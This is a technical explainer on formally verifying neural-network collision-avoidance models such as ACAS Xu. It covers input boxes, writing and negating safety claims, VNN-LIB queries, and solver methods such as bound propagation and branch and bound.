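# Formal verification of learned collision-avoidance models: writing safety claims over sensor-derived input ranges

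## Learned collision-avoidance models and what verification asks of them

Formal verification of a learned collision-avoidance model means proving that the model's output meets a stated safety condition for every input within stated limits. Engineers train such a model on data instead of writing it as rules. It takes measurements of two or more vehicles, such as the distance between them, the direction from one to another and their speeds, and returns a collision prediction, an advisory or a control action. This report calls all such functions *vehicle-interaction models*. Proof is needed because a wrong output can send a vehicle towards the collision the model was meant to prevent, and because nobody can predict a trained network's behaviour by reading its weights.

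Some vehicle-interaction models only classify an encounter as colliding or non-colliding and leave the response to another part of the vehicle. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, trained such a predictor on simulated encounters between two vehicles on curved paths. Controllers and advisory systems instead return an action, such as an acceleration for a car on a highway or a left turn for an aircraft. This difference affects what verification can show. A predictor's label can be checked directly, because anyone who knows the paths of two vehicles can compute whether they collide. Whether an advisory is good depends on what the aircraft do afterwards, so any condition on the advisory alone is a proxy for the outcome that people care about.

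### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, an advisory system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, the designated successor to the rule-based system that large airliners carry today. Such systems are the last layer of protection, most active in the final minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X replaces hand-written rules with a table of numbers. Its designers model an encounter as a sequence of states in which each action leads to the next state with some probability. They assign a large penalty to a collision and a small one to each alert, then work backwards in time to compute the average total penalty for taking each action in each state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and selects the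 action with the lowest average penalty.

The score tables are difficult to fit in an aircraft's onboard memory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the raw table for horizontal manoeuvres takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 still left 120 million states with five scores each, which took up more than 2 GB, while the target for older avionics was less than 120 MB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed for the thinned table at 4 GiB or more, while even the latest variants of one flight management computer have only 512 MB.

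Julian and his co-authors therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table. A single large network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of two of the seven variables that describe an encounter: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) and the previous advisory (five values). The system runs only the network that fits the current situation.

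Each small network has five continuous inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the bearing of the intruder from the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship), the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and the two aircraft's speeds. A tracking module estimates these inputs from sensor measurements, so each carries some error. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3.0 degrees per second).

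Verification researchers adopted the networks described in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the solver of the same name. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total (ReLU is defined below), and selects the advisory with the *lowest* score. This is easy to get wrong because Julian and his co-authors, like Christensen and co-authors, select the highest score. If someone copies a condition between the two conventions without reversing it, the condition forbids the best advisory instead of the worst. The 45 networks are early prototypes, but *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, still uses them as a benchmark.

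### Networks, boxes and requirements

A *feed-forward network* computes its output in layers, with no loops. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, then sums the results and adds a constant. In a hidden layer, the unit then applies an activation function to the sum. ACAS Xu networks use the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If x is the list of values entering a hidden layer, W its table of weights and b its list of constants, the layer returns max(0, Wx + b), with the maximum taken entry by entry. The output layer of an ACAS Xu network omits the ReLU, and its five sums are the scores. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed.

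*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives about the simplest possible example of a ReLU function, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). Its graph is flat at zero up to x = −0.5 and then rises in a straight line. A network with hundreds of ReLUs has far more pieces, but each piece is still linear, and verification relies heavily on this.

An *input box* is the set of inputs in which each measurement lies between a fixed lower and upper bound. It is a rectangle when there are two inputs and five-dimensional for ACAS Xu, which has five. A *requirement* is the condition that the model's output must meet for the inputs being checked. The two boxes below come from the ten properties that Katz and colleagues set out to prove in *Reluplex*. Angles increase counter-clockwise, so a positive bearing means the intruder is to the left.

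| Input | Narrow box | Wide box |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | 250 to 400 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Bearing of intruder (rad) | 0.2 to 0.4 | −3.141592 to 3.141592 |
| Relative heading (rad) | −3.141592 to −3.136592 | −3.141592 to 3.141592 |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | 100 to 400 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | 0 to 400 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Requirement | "Strong right" has the lowest score | Neither strong turn has the lowest score |

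The narrow box describes an intruder close by, ahead and to the left, flying in almost the opposite direction. The wide box covers nearly any horizontal geometry, and its requirement applies to a network used when vertical separation is large and a hard turn would be pointless.

Neither requirement is close to a full description of good collision avoidance. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can write a full description for tasks such as image recognition, so verification is limited to particular properties that the output should have. For ACAS Xu, however, the original table can serve as a reference. Christensen and colleagues require their system to agree with the table at every grid point. The Reluplex properties are less demanding at any one input, but they also apply to all the real-valued inputs between the grid points.

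### What tests leave open and what a proof adds

A test evaluates the model at one input. It is tempting to assume that a network which behaves well at many neighbouring inputs also behaves well between them, but three ReLUs are enough to break that assumption. Take the made-up network

f(x) = 200 · [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.51)]

on the box from 0 to 1, with the requirement that the output stay below 0.5. Testing it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gives 101 outputs, all of them zero. Yet between 0.50 and 0.51 the output climbs to 1 and falls back again. The tests straddle the spike.

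Random sampling avoids the regular grid, though not the gap. Suppose that one millionth of a box violates the requirement and that a tester draws 1.5 million inputs uniformly and independently from the box. The probability that every one of them misses the violating part is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,500,000 ≈ e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22.

So more than one in five such campaigns would find no violations in a faulty model. About 4.6 million samples would reduce that to one in a hundred, but the tester would have to know the violating fraction beforehand to choose that number, and no finite number of samples reduces the chance to zero.

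A region with one millionth of the volume of a five-dimensional box can still be large, because its sides can each be 6.3 per cent as long as those of the box. In the wide box of the table, such a region spans 3,800 ft in distance, 23 degrees in both bearing and relative heading, and about 70 ft/s in each speed. A pilot would regard that as a whole class of encounters. The narrow box has about six billionths of the wide box's volume, so 1.5 million uniform samples from the wide box would miss it entirely more than 99 times in 100.

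Earlier certification work on the system did run 1.5 million simulated encounters, according to Katz and colleagues in *Reluplex*, who judge that number insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous network. The 0.22 does not apply to those simulations, because each was a whole encounter with many decisions in it, not a uniform draw from a box. Such simulations can also estimate a rate, which a proof over a box cannot. In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.451 in 10,000 with their final networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. These estimates address whether the networks are safe enough on average but, as Julian and colleagues acknowledge, cannot show that a particular bad advisory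 never occurs.

Testing amounts to proof only when the model can receive finitely many inputs and someone tests them all. Christensen and colleagues design their system to meet this condition, using a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with three inputs per network. They evaluate each network at all 53,792 points of its grid and store a correction wherever it disagrees with the table. In operation, the system rounds every measured state to the nearest grid point. This guarantees agreement with the table, but not that the nearest grid point is a good substitute for the real state. The grid has 41 values for the full circle of bearings, so neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart on average.

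A proof over a box works from the structure of the network rather than a record of its outputs, so it needs no such rounding. The spike's three ReLUs have their kinks at 0.5, 0.505 and 0.51, so its graph consists of four straight pieces. Each piece takes its largest value at one of its ends, so evaluating the function at five points (the three kinks and the two ends of the box) checks the requirement for every real number between 0 and 1. Here it reveals the violation that 101 tests missed. With five inputs and 300 ReLUs, there are too many pieces to list by hand, so a solver treats the inputs as unknown numbers between their bounds and searches for values that violate the requirement. If it can establish that there are none, the requirement holds throughout the box. Reluplex took nearly five and a half hours to do this for the narrow box and ran out of time on the wide one.

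Such a proof is exact, but it applies only to one trained network with its current weights, and retraining voids it. It also doesn't cover the rest of the advisory system. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu evaluates several possible states in flight, weights each by its probability and averages the scores before it selects the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose the requirement is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score, and that the system considers two states equally likely. In the first, "clear of conflict" scores 1, "weak left" scores 0 and everything else scores 10. In the second, "clear of conflict" scores 1, "weak right" scores 0 and everything else scores 10. The network meets the requirement in both states. After averaging, however, "clear of conflict" scores 1 and each weak turn scores 5, so the system issues "clear of conflict". A requirement that one particular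 advisory always has the lowest score still holds after averaging, provided that all the states lie in the box.

The result also holds only within the input bounds. The proof for the narrow box does not cover an intruder at 401 ft, or one at 300 ft whose relative heading is one degree outside the box. The requirement constrains only the network's output, not what happens afterward. Every intruder in the narrow box is already less than 500 ft away, inside the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision, and the network is the one used when aircraft have no time left before they lose vertical separation. "Strong right" may well be the best advice there, but the proof does not establish that the turn comes early enough to help.

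## Writing the verification claim and the falsification claim

Before a solver can check a requirement such as "the car must brake when it is close to the vehicle ahead and closing in fast", someone has to define which distances count as close, which closing speeds count as fast and which output counts as braking. The requirement then becomes a formula about every input in a box, and the solver is given the negation of that formula. A mistake in writing or negating the formula can reverse the meaning of the solver's answer.

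### From a sentence to a formula

Take an invented model with two inputs: the gap g to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and the closing speed c, in metres per second. It computes the score

s(g, c) = 2 · ReLU(c) − ReLU(g + c − 12)

and brakes when s is positive.

With the inputs named, the next step is to fix the input box B. Suppose the engineers take "close" to mean 5 to 20 m and "closing in fast" to mean 10 to 30 m/s. B is then the set of all pairs (g, c) with 5 ≤ g ≤ 20 and 10 ≤ c ≤ 30. The requirement R is a condition on the output, here s > 0, because that is when the model brakes. Together they give the *verification claim*:

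**for all x in B, R(f(x))**

Here x is a list of input values, f is the model, and R(f(x)) means that the output at x meets the requirement. In the example, the claim is that s(g, c) > 0 for every g in [5, 20] and every c in [10, 30].

The claim "for all x in B, R(f(x))" means "for all x, *if* x is in B, *then* R(f(x))". *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses this form and calls the two parts the pre-condition and the post-condition. For an input outside B, the "if" part is false, so the claim holds for that input whatever the model outputs. For example, at a gap of 50 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the score is −28 and the model does not brake, but this input is outside B and has no bearing on the claim. The claim also allows the model to brake outside B, so a rule against needless braking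 would need its own box and its own requirement.

A short calculation settles the example. Throughout B, c is at least 10, so ReLU(c) = c. The sum g + c − 12 is at least 5 + 10 − 12 = 3, so the other ReLU also leaves its value unchanged. Therefore

s = 2c − (g + c − 12) = c − g + 12.

The function s decreases with the gap and increases with the closing speed, so its minimum over B is at the largest gap and the lowest closing speed, where s(20, 10) = 2. Since this minimum is above 0, the verification claim holds.

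### The opposite claim

The *falsification claim* is that the box contains a violation:

**there exists x in B with not R(f(x))**

The falsification claim is "there exists x such that x is in B *and* not R(f(x))". In the example, it means that some gap and closing speed in the box give s ≤ 0.

Exactly one of the two claims is true. To prove this, let V be the set of inputs in B whose output violates R. If V is empty, the output for every input in B satisfies R, so the verification claim is true and the falsification claim is false. Otherwise, some input in B has an output that violates R, so the falsification claim is true and the verification claim is false.

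Logical symbols give the same result. The negation of "for all x, if x is in B then R(f(x))" is "there exists x for which that if-statement is false". An if-statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, so the negation becomes "there exists x such that x is in B and R(f(x)) is false".

The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. If the model draws random numbers as it runs, the engineers must treat those numbers as additional inputs with their own bounds.

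Solvers test the falsification claim by searching for a counterexample, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) call the dual problem in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. *SAT* (satisfiable) means that a violating input exists. *UNSAT* (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the verification claim is true. Newcomers can easily misread UNSAT as "requirement not satisfied", but it is the result engineers want.

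### "At least zero" or "above zero"

Suppose the engineers lower the minimum closing speed from 10 to 8 m/s. Both ReLUs still leave their inputs unchanged, so s = c − g + 12 as before, but the minimum is now s(20, 8) = 0. The verdict therefore depends on whether they wrote the requirement as s ≥ 0 or s > 0.

| Requirement | Falsification claim | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| s > 0 | Some input in the box gives s ≤ 0 | SAT, at (20, 8) |
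| s ≥ 0 | Some input in the box gives s < 0 | UNSAT |

The model brakes only when s is positive, so it does not brake at (20, 8), where s is zero. "Above zero" is therefore the correct translation, since "at least zero" would certify a model that fails at that corner of the box. The model fails only there, because s ≤ 0 requires g to exceed c by at least 12, which happens nowhere else in the box.

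The same mistake can occur during negation. The negation of s > 0 is s ≤ 0. If someone writes s < 0 instead, the solver returns UNSAT and the failure at the corner goes unnoticed.

Some solvers accept only non-strict comparisons. Katz and colleagues present Reluplex with =, ≤ and ≥, and leave strict inequalities to known extensions. The requirement s > 0 suits such a solver because its violation is s ≤ 0. The violation of s ≥ 0 is s < 0, so the engineers would have to submit s ≤ 0 instead. UNSAT would still prove the requirement, but the solver might return SAT for a point such as (20, 8), where s is exactly 0 and the requirement holds.

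Numerical tolerances raise the same problem. Because computers round numbers, earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the annual contest between neural network verifiers, accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by a small amount. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that this tolerance changes the claim itself, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the running example, where closing speeds start at 8 m/s and the requirement is s ≥ 0, the verification claim is true. But a closing speed of 7.9999 m/s at a gap of 20 m gives s = −0.0001, and a tolerance of 0.0001 on the bounds would admit that input as a counterexample.

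Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its bounds exactly, but its output can miss the violation condition by up to 0.0001 and still earn full points. The organisers do not use such a near miss to overrule another tool's UNSAT result. Engineers can avoid most such disputes by requiring a margin. The minimum of s on the original box is 2, so even the requirement s ≥ 1 holds, and an error of 0.0001 cannot change the verdict.

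### Errors in the connective, the box and the sign

People who write "for all" claims often use "and" where they need "if". The formula "for all x, x is in B *and* R(f(x))" requires every possible input to lie in the box. A gap of 50 m lies outside it, so the formula is false even for a perfect model.

The matching mistake under "there exists" is to write "*if* x is in B, *then* not R(f(x))". An if-statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so any input outside the box satisfies this formula. A solver could return SAT with a gap of 50 m, which is outside the box and so is not a counterexample. The two faulty formulas are negations of each other, so an engineer who checks only that one negates the other will miss the mistake. It is safer to check that each returned input lies in the box.

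An empty box causes the opposite problem by making every requirement appear to hold. If someone swaps the bounds on the gap and writes g ≥ 20 and g ≤ 5, no input qualifies, so the solver returns UNSAT even for an absurd requirement such as s > 1,000,000. The verification claim is then true only because no inputs exist to violate it. Equal bounds don't cause this problem. Katz and colleagues' property φ4 fixes the relative heading at exactly 0, which makes the box flat but not empty, though the proof covers only that heading.

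One way to detect an empty box is to query the solver for any input within the bounds, with no condition on the output. The solver should return SAT. A stronger check is to run the full query on a deliberately broken model, such as one whose score is always −1. If the solver still returns UNSAT, either the box is empty or the output condition is wrong.

Sign errors are harder to catch because the faulty formula is usually a sensible requirement itself. In the braking example, a high score leads to action, but the ACAS Xu networks from *Reluplex* select the advisory with the lowest score. Brix and colleagues give an ACAS Xu example in which the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Their sentence requires that neither strong turn be the worst option, but their formula requires that neither have the lowest score. Because the lowest score marks the best option in the *Reluplex* networks,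 the formula forbids a strong turn in a head-on encounter, where the aircraft may need one most. The formula would match the sentence only for networks that select the advisory with the highest score.

The *Reluplex* properties restrict both the highest and the lowest scores. For a distant and much slower intruder, φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, meaning it is never the worst choice. For a nearby intruder, φ3 requires that it never have the lowest score, meaning the network never selects it. If someone reversed the comparisons in φ3, a well-behaved network would probably fail, because "clear of conflict" ought to be the worst choice there. Engineers can guard against this mistake by running the network on one encounter with an obvious answer and checking whether the right advisory has the highest or the lowest score.

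### ACAS Xu property φ3 in full

Under φ3, the network must not select "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Katz and colleagues list the input bounds for φ3 in their appendix but give no upper limit for three of the inputs. The missing limits can be taken from the full input ranges in their property φ7.

| Input | Bounds in φ3 | Complete bounds |
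|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ (ft) | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Bearing of intruder θ (rad) | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Relative heading ψ (rad) | ψ ≥ 3.10 | 3.10 to 3.141592 |
| Ownship speed v_own (ft/s) | v_own ≥ 980 | 980 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed v_int (ft/s) | v_int ≥ 960 | 960 to 1,200 |

The input box covers far fewer situations than the sentence describes. "Directly ahead" corresponds to the bearing and "moving towards the ownship" to the relative heading, but the sentence doesn't limit the distance to a 300 ft band or the property to fast aircraft. At the speeds in the box, the two aircraft close at roughly 1,940 to 2,400 ft/s and would meet in less than a second. φ3 is therefore a minimum standard and doesn't test whether the advice comes in time.

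The heading bounds are also one-sided. Relative headings of π and −π both mean that the aircraft fly in exactly opposite directions. The box covers intruders up to 2.4 degrees from that heading on one side, but excludes their mirror images, which have headings between −3.141592 and −3.10. Covering both sides takes two boxes joined by "or", which is how Katz and colleagues handle the bearing in φ6. Joining them with "and" would produce an empty box, since no number is both above 3.10 and below −3.10.

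Now for the output. Write y_COC for the score of "clear of conflict", and y_WL, y_WR, y_SL and y_SR for the weak and strong turns to the left and right. "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score if at least one other score is lower, so the requirement is

y_WL < y_COC **or** y_WR < y_COC **or** y_SL < y_COC **or** y_SR < y_COC.

Negation reverses each comparison and turns each "or" into "and". The falsification claim is therefore that some (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int) in the box gives

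y_COC ≤ y_WL **and** y_COC ≤ y_WR **and** y_COC ≤ y_SL **and** y_COC ≤ y_SR.

φ3 is really 42 claims, one for each network to which it applies. It leaves out the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and 60, 80 or 100 seconds until the loss of vertical separation, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be the right advice there. Reluplex answered UNSAT for all 42, in just under eight hours altogether.

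Strictness matters here too, because scores can tie. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes one specification to several solvers, states the output condition of φ3 in two ways. Its introductory formula requires y_COC to be *greater than or equal to* at least one other score. The submitted file requires "clear of conflict" not to be a minimum, so some other score must be strictly lower. Suppose "clear of conflict" and "weak left" both score 3 and the rest score 10. This output satisfies the introductory formula but violates the condition in the submitted file. The strict version is the safe one, because a program that reads the scores in order and keeps the first of several equal minima would issue "clear of conflict", which comes first in the list.

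### Splitting "or" into separate queries

The falsification claim for φ3 contains only "and", so each network needs a single query. If a requirement says that one advisory must always have the lowest score, its falsification claim uses "or" instead. For example, φ5 requires this of "strong right" over a different box from φ3's, with the intruder only 250 to 400 ft away, ahead and to the left. A violation occurs if "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right" *or* "strong left" scores lower than "strong right".

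*Verifying a specification*, part of the documentation for the specification tool Vehicle, notes that a single property often has to become many queries because many solvers do not accept "or". CAISAR automatically splits the property for the solver Marabou and combines the answers. φ5 would need four queries, each with the same box and one of the four comparisons. The split is valid because "some input does P or Q" is true exactly when "some input does P" is true or "some input does Q" is true. The engineers have proved φ5 only if all four queries return UNSAT, and a single SAT refutes it.

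The verification claim cannot be split in the same way, because "every input satisfies P or Q" does not imply that every input satisfies P or that every input satisfies Q. In φ3, "weak left" might beat "clear of conflict" in one half of the box and "weak right" might beat it in the other, with no single turn beating it throughout. An engineer who tried to prove the four alternatives one at a time would then fail on all four, even though the network meets the requirement.

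### The query in VNN-LIB

Before 2020, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, each verifier had its own format for properties. VNN-LIB is now the common one. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, describe the design of an earlier version. The network itself sits in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format for trained models. In the notation of version 1.0, the query for the braking example is:

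```
(assert (>= X0 5.0))
(assert (<= X0 20.0))
(assert (>= X1 10.0))
(assert (<= X1 30.0))
(assert (<= Y0 0.0))
```

X0 is the gap, X1 the closing speed and Y0 the score. The comparison sign comes before the two values it compares, so the first line means X0 ≥ 5. All the lines must hold at once, as the "and" in the falsification claim requires.

The last line states the *violation* of the requirement. Ladner and colleagues say in the competition rules that a specification defines a counterexample. If the last line instead states the requirement, Y0 > 0, the solver returns SAT for the correct model, because any input at which the model brakes satisfies that condition. A model that never brakes would get UNSAT and appear to pass.

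In version 2.0, φ3 looks like this, after an opening line (omitted here) that gives the version number:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(assert (>= X[0] 1500.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1800.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.06))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.06))
(assert (>= X[2] 3.10))
(assert (<= X[2] 3.141592))
(assert (>= X[3] 980.0))
(assert (<= X[3] 1200.0))
(assert (>= X[4] 960.0))
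(assert (<= X[4] 1200.0))

(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
```

The inputs follow the order of the table, and Y[0] is the score for "clear of conflict". The other four scores are for the turns, and their order does not affect φ3. The bounds are given here in physical units to make them easier to read, but the published networks take rescaled inputs, so a working file would contain the rescaled bounds.

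*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out its theory and explains what version 1.0 had left open. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so solvers had adopted incompatible variants of the language. It also had no formal definition of what a query meant, so nobody could prove that a solver, or a tool that generated queries, handled one correctly. Version 2.0 supplies both. The falsification claim is now part of the standard, which defines a query as the question of whether some assignment of values to the inputs makes every assertion true for the given networks.

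Version 2.0 also requires authors to declare the number type. Networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, while many solvers treat them as exact functions of real numbers. A query that declares its inputs and outputs as `float32` concerns the rounded computation. Declaring them as `real`, as in the φ3 query above, explicitly allows the solver to use the exact function, and the author accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. The exact and rounded results can differ when a score lies very close to the boundary of the requirement.

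Another addition lets one query refer to several runs of a network. Some requirements need this because they compare two inputs. For the braking model, one might require that a shorter gap at the same closing speed never lowers the score:

for all (g, c) and (h, c) in B, if h ≤ g then s(h, c) ≥ s(g, c).

A counterexample is then a pair of inputs. In version 1.0, engineers had to merge two copies of the network into one file to ask about such a pair. In version 2.0, they can declare the network twice and mark the second declaration as equal to the first, which also lets the solver reuse its results from one copy. VNN-COMP 2026 included two new ACAS Xu benchmarks available only in version 2.0. One covers monotonicity, the kind of property in this example.

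The original ACAS Xu benchmark was available in both versions, with 45 networks, ten specifications and 186 combinations to check. *Reluplex* lists only 171 combinations after its stated exclusions. Applying φ1 to φ4 to all 45 networks and φ5 to φ10 to one network each gives 186. If the organisers counted this way, the benchmark includes φ3 for the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. A SAT answer for φ3 on one of those networks would be a correct answer to the query, but not a violation of φ3 as Katz and colleagues defined it.

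## How a solver decides the claim, and what each answer proves

A box contains infinitely many inputs, so a solver cannot run the model on each one and instead works with whole sets of inputs. For the braking model, the solver computes a lower bound for each set, a number that the score s never falls below in that set. If the bound is above zero, the requirement s > 0 holds throughout the set. If the bound is zero or less, the result is inconclusive, because the lowest score in the set may be higher than the bound.

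### Interval arithmetic and splitting the box

*Interval arithmetic*, the simplest way to get a bound, replaces every number in a calculation with a range. The braking model computes s(g, c) = 2 · ReLU(c) − ReLU(g + c − 12), and the box covers gaps g from 5 to 20 m and closing speeds c from 10 to 30 m/s.

- ReLU(c) lies between 10 and 30, so 2 · ReLU(c) lies between 20 and 60.
- g + c − 12 lies between 5 + 10 − 12 = 3 and 20 + 30 − 12 = 38, and the ReLU leaves this range unchanged.
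- The difference is therefore at least 20 − 38 = −18 and at most 60 − 3 = 57.

The true minimum of s is 2, so the bound s ≥ −18 is correct but too loose to decide the claim. Interval arithmetic does not track which input each range came from, so it combines c = 10 in the first term with c = 30 in the second, even though an encounter has only one closing speed.

Splitting the box reduces this error. If the closing speed ranges only from a to b, the same steps give

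s ≥ 2a − (20 + b − 12) = 2a − b − 8.

The solver can halve the range of closing speeds, keep the halves with a positive bound and halve the others again.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Lower bound on s | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | −18 | Split at 20 |
| 20 to 30 | 2 | Proved |
| 10 to 20 | −8 | Split at 15 |
| 15 to 20 | 2 | Proved |
| 10 to 15 | −3 | Split at 12.5 |
| 12.5 to 15 | 2 | Proved |
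| 10 to 12.5 | −0.5 | Split at 11.25 |
| 11.25 to 12.5 | 2 | Proved |
| 10 to 11.25 | 0.75 | Proved |

The solver proved the claim on each of five boxes that together cover the original box, so the claim is true. The five boxes are narrowest near 10 m/s, where the score comes closest to zero.

The solver also has to choose the right input to split. Splitting only the gap would never work here, because even for a fixed gap g, the bound over all closing speeds is 20 − (g + 18) = 2 − g, which is negative for every gap in the box.

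Sometimes a solver can go on splitting forever without proving a true claim. For example, if closing speeds start at 8 m/s, the requirement s ≥ 0 is true, with s = 0 at the corner (20, 8). Any piece of the box that contains this corner has closing speeds from 8 to some b above 8, so its lower bound is 16 − b − 8 = 8 − b, which is negative however narrow the piece is.

### Linear bounds

*Linear bounds* remove the cause of the error by describing each unit with a formula in the inputs instead of a range. For the braking model, this gives the formula from the previous section, s = c − g + 12, so s ≥ 10 − 20 + 12 = 2. The solver subtracts the formulas before it inserts numbers, so the two appearances of c partly cancel and the bound equals the true minimum without splitting. The same formula settles the corner case above, because it gives a minimum of exactly 0 when closing speeds start at 8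 m/s.

In a deeper network, the solver carries such formulas through the layers. The verifier α,β-CROWN is based on this method. It won the contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and won again in 2026.

### ReLUs whose input can take either sign

A linear formula can replace a ReLU exactly only if the ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the box. Such a ReLU is *stable*. An *unstable* ReLU has an input z that ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, so its graph bends at z = 0 and no straight line matches it.

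Ehlers encloses the graph in a triangle. If y is the ReLU's output, the three sides are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two follow the flat and rising parts of the graph, and the third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Every input-output pair the ReLU can produce lies in the triangle, so a bound that holds for the whole triangle also holds for the network. But the triangle also contains pairs the ReLU cannot produce, which makes the bounds looser.

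The slack grows with the range of z. The triangle's area is −l · u/2, which is 12 for the range from −4 to 6. Halving the range to −2 to 3 reduces the area to 3. The largest vertical error, at z = 0, is −l · u/(u − l), which falls from 2.4 to 1.2. A wider input box usually gives each ReLU a wider range and makes more ReLUs unstable, both of which loosen the bounds.

The braking model shows the effect if gaps start at 0 m instead of 5 m. The second ReLU's input, z = g + c − 12, then ranges from −2 to 38, so the ReLU is unstable. The upper side of its triangle is y ≤ 0.95(z + 2). At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, z is 18 and y can be as large as 19 within the triangle. The lower bound on the score is 20 − 19 = 1 instead of the true 2, which is still enough for a proof.

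Now suppose closing speeds also start at 9 m/s. The true minimum is 1, at (20, 9), so the requirement still holds. But z ranges from −3 to 38, and at (20, 9), where z is 17, the triangle allows y to reach 38 × 20/41 ≈ 18.54. The lower bound becomes 18 − 18.54 = −0.54, and the proof fails.

A solver that uses only the triangle constraints would treat the pair z = 17 and y = 18.54 as a violation. Running the model at (20, 9) gives y = 17 and a score of 1, so the violation is spurious. A verifier that uses relaxations must therefore run the real network on a candidate before it returns SAT.

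The solver can often shrink the triangles before splitting anything. Ehlers starts with interval arithmetic to get a range for every unit. He then adds the condition that the requirement is violated and computes the smallest and largest value each unit can take under all the conditions together. These ranges are narrower because they only have to cover inputs that might violate the requirement. The narrower ranges give smaller triangles, which narrow the ranges further, so the solver can repeat the process.

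### Splitting ReLUs into cases

Another way to complete the failed proof is to treat the two sides of the kink separately:

- If z ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, so s = c − g + 12 ≥ 9 − 20 + 12 = 1.
- If z ≤ 0, the ReLU returns 0, so s = 2c ≥ 18.

The two cases cover every input, and the score is positive in both. Splitting the gap at 10 m would also work. In the half with larger gaps, z is at least 7, so the ReLU is stable and the bound is exact. In the other half, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of about 9. Splitting the gap did not help with interval arithmetic, so the best split depends on the kind of bound as well as on the model.

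*Branch and bound* is the general form of this procedure. The solver computes a bound for the whole problem and stops if the bound proves the requirement. Otherwise it branches, by splitting an input's range or fixing the sign of a ReLU's input, and bounds each branch the same way. It answers UNSAT when it has proved every branch and SAT as soon as it finds a real violation.

Splitting on ReLUs must end. Once the solver has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is linear in that branch, and a *linear program* (a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities) decides that branch exactly. The difficulty is that n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ branches, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ if all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network are unstable.

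Solvers avoid checking most of these combinations by ruling out partial choices. If the signs of ten ReLUs already lead to a contradiction, the solver can discard all 2²⁹⁰ ways of choosing the others. Ehlers's solver also identifies which of the ten choices caused the contradiction and records that combination so that it never tries it again. Each choice also narrows the ranges of other units, which makes more ReLUs stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs left all the others stable.

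The amount of work therefore depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, and this number can differ between two networks that compute the same function. According to Ladner and colleagues, one benchmark in the 2026 competition uses older test problems, including ACAS Xu, with the networks rewritten so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the function stays the same. PyRAT, a verifier that solved every problem in the original ACAS Xu benchmark, solved 94 of the 120 problems in this one.

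### Why no solver is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues prove that deciding the falsification claim for ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A solution to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

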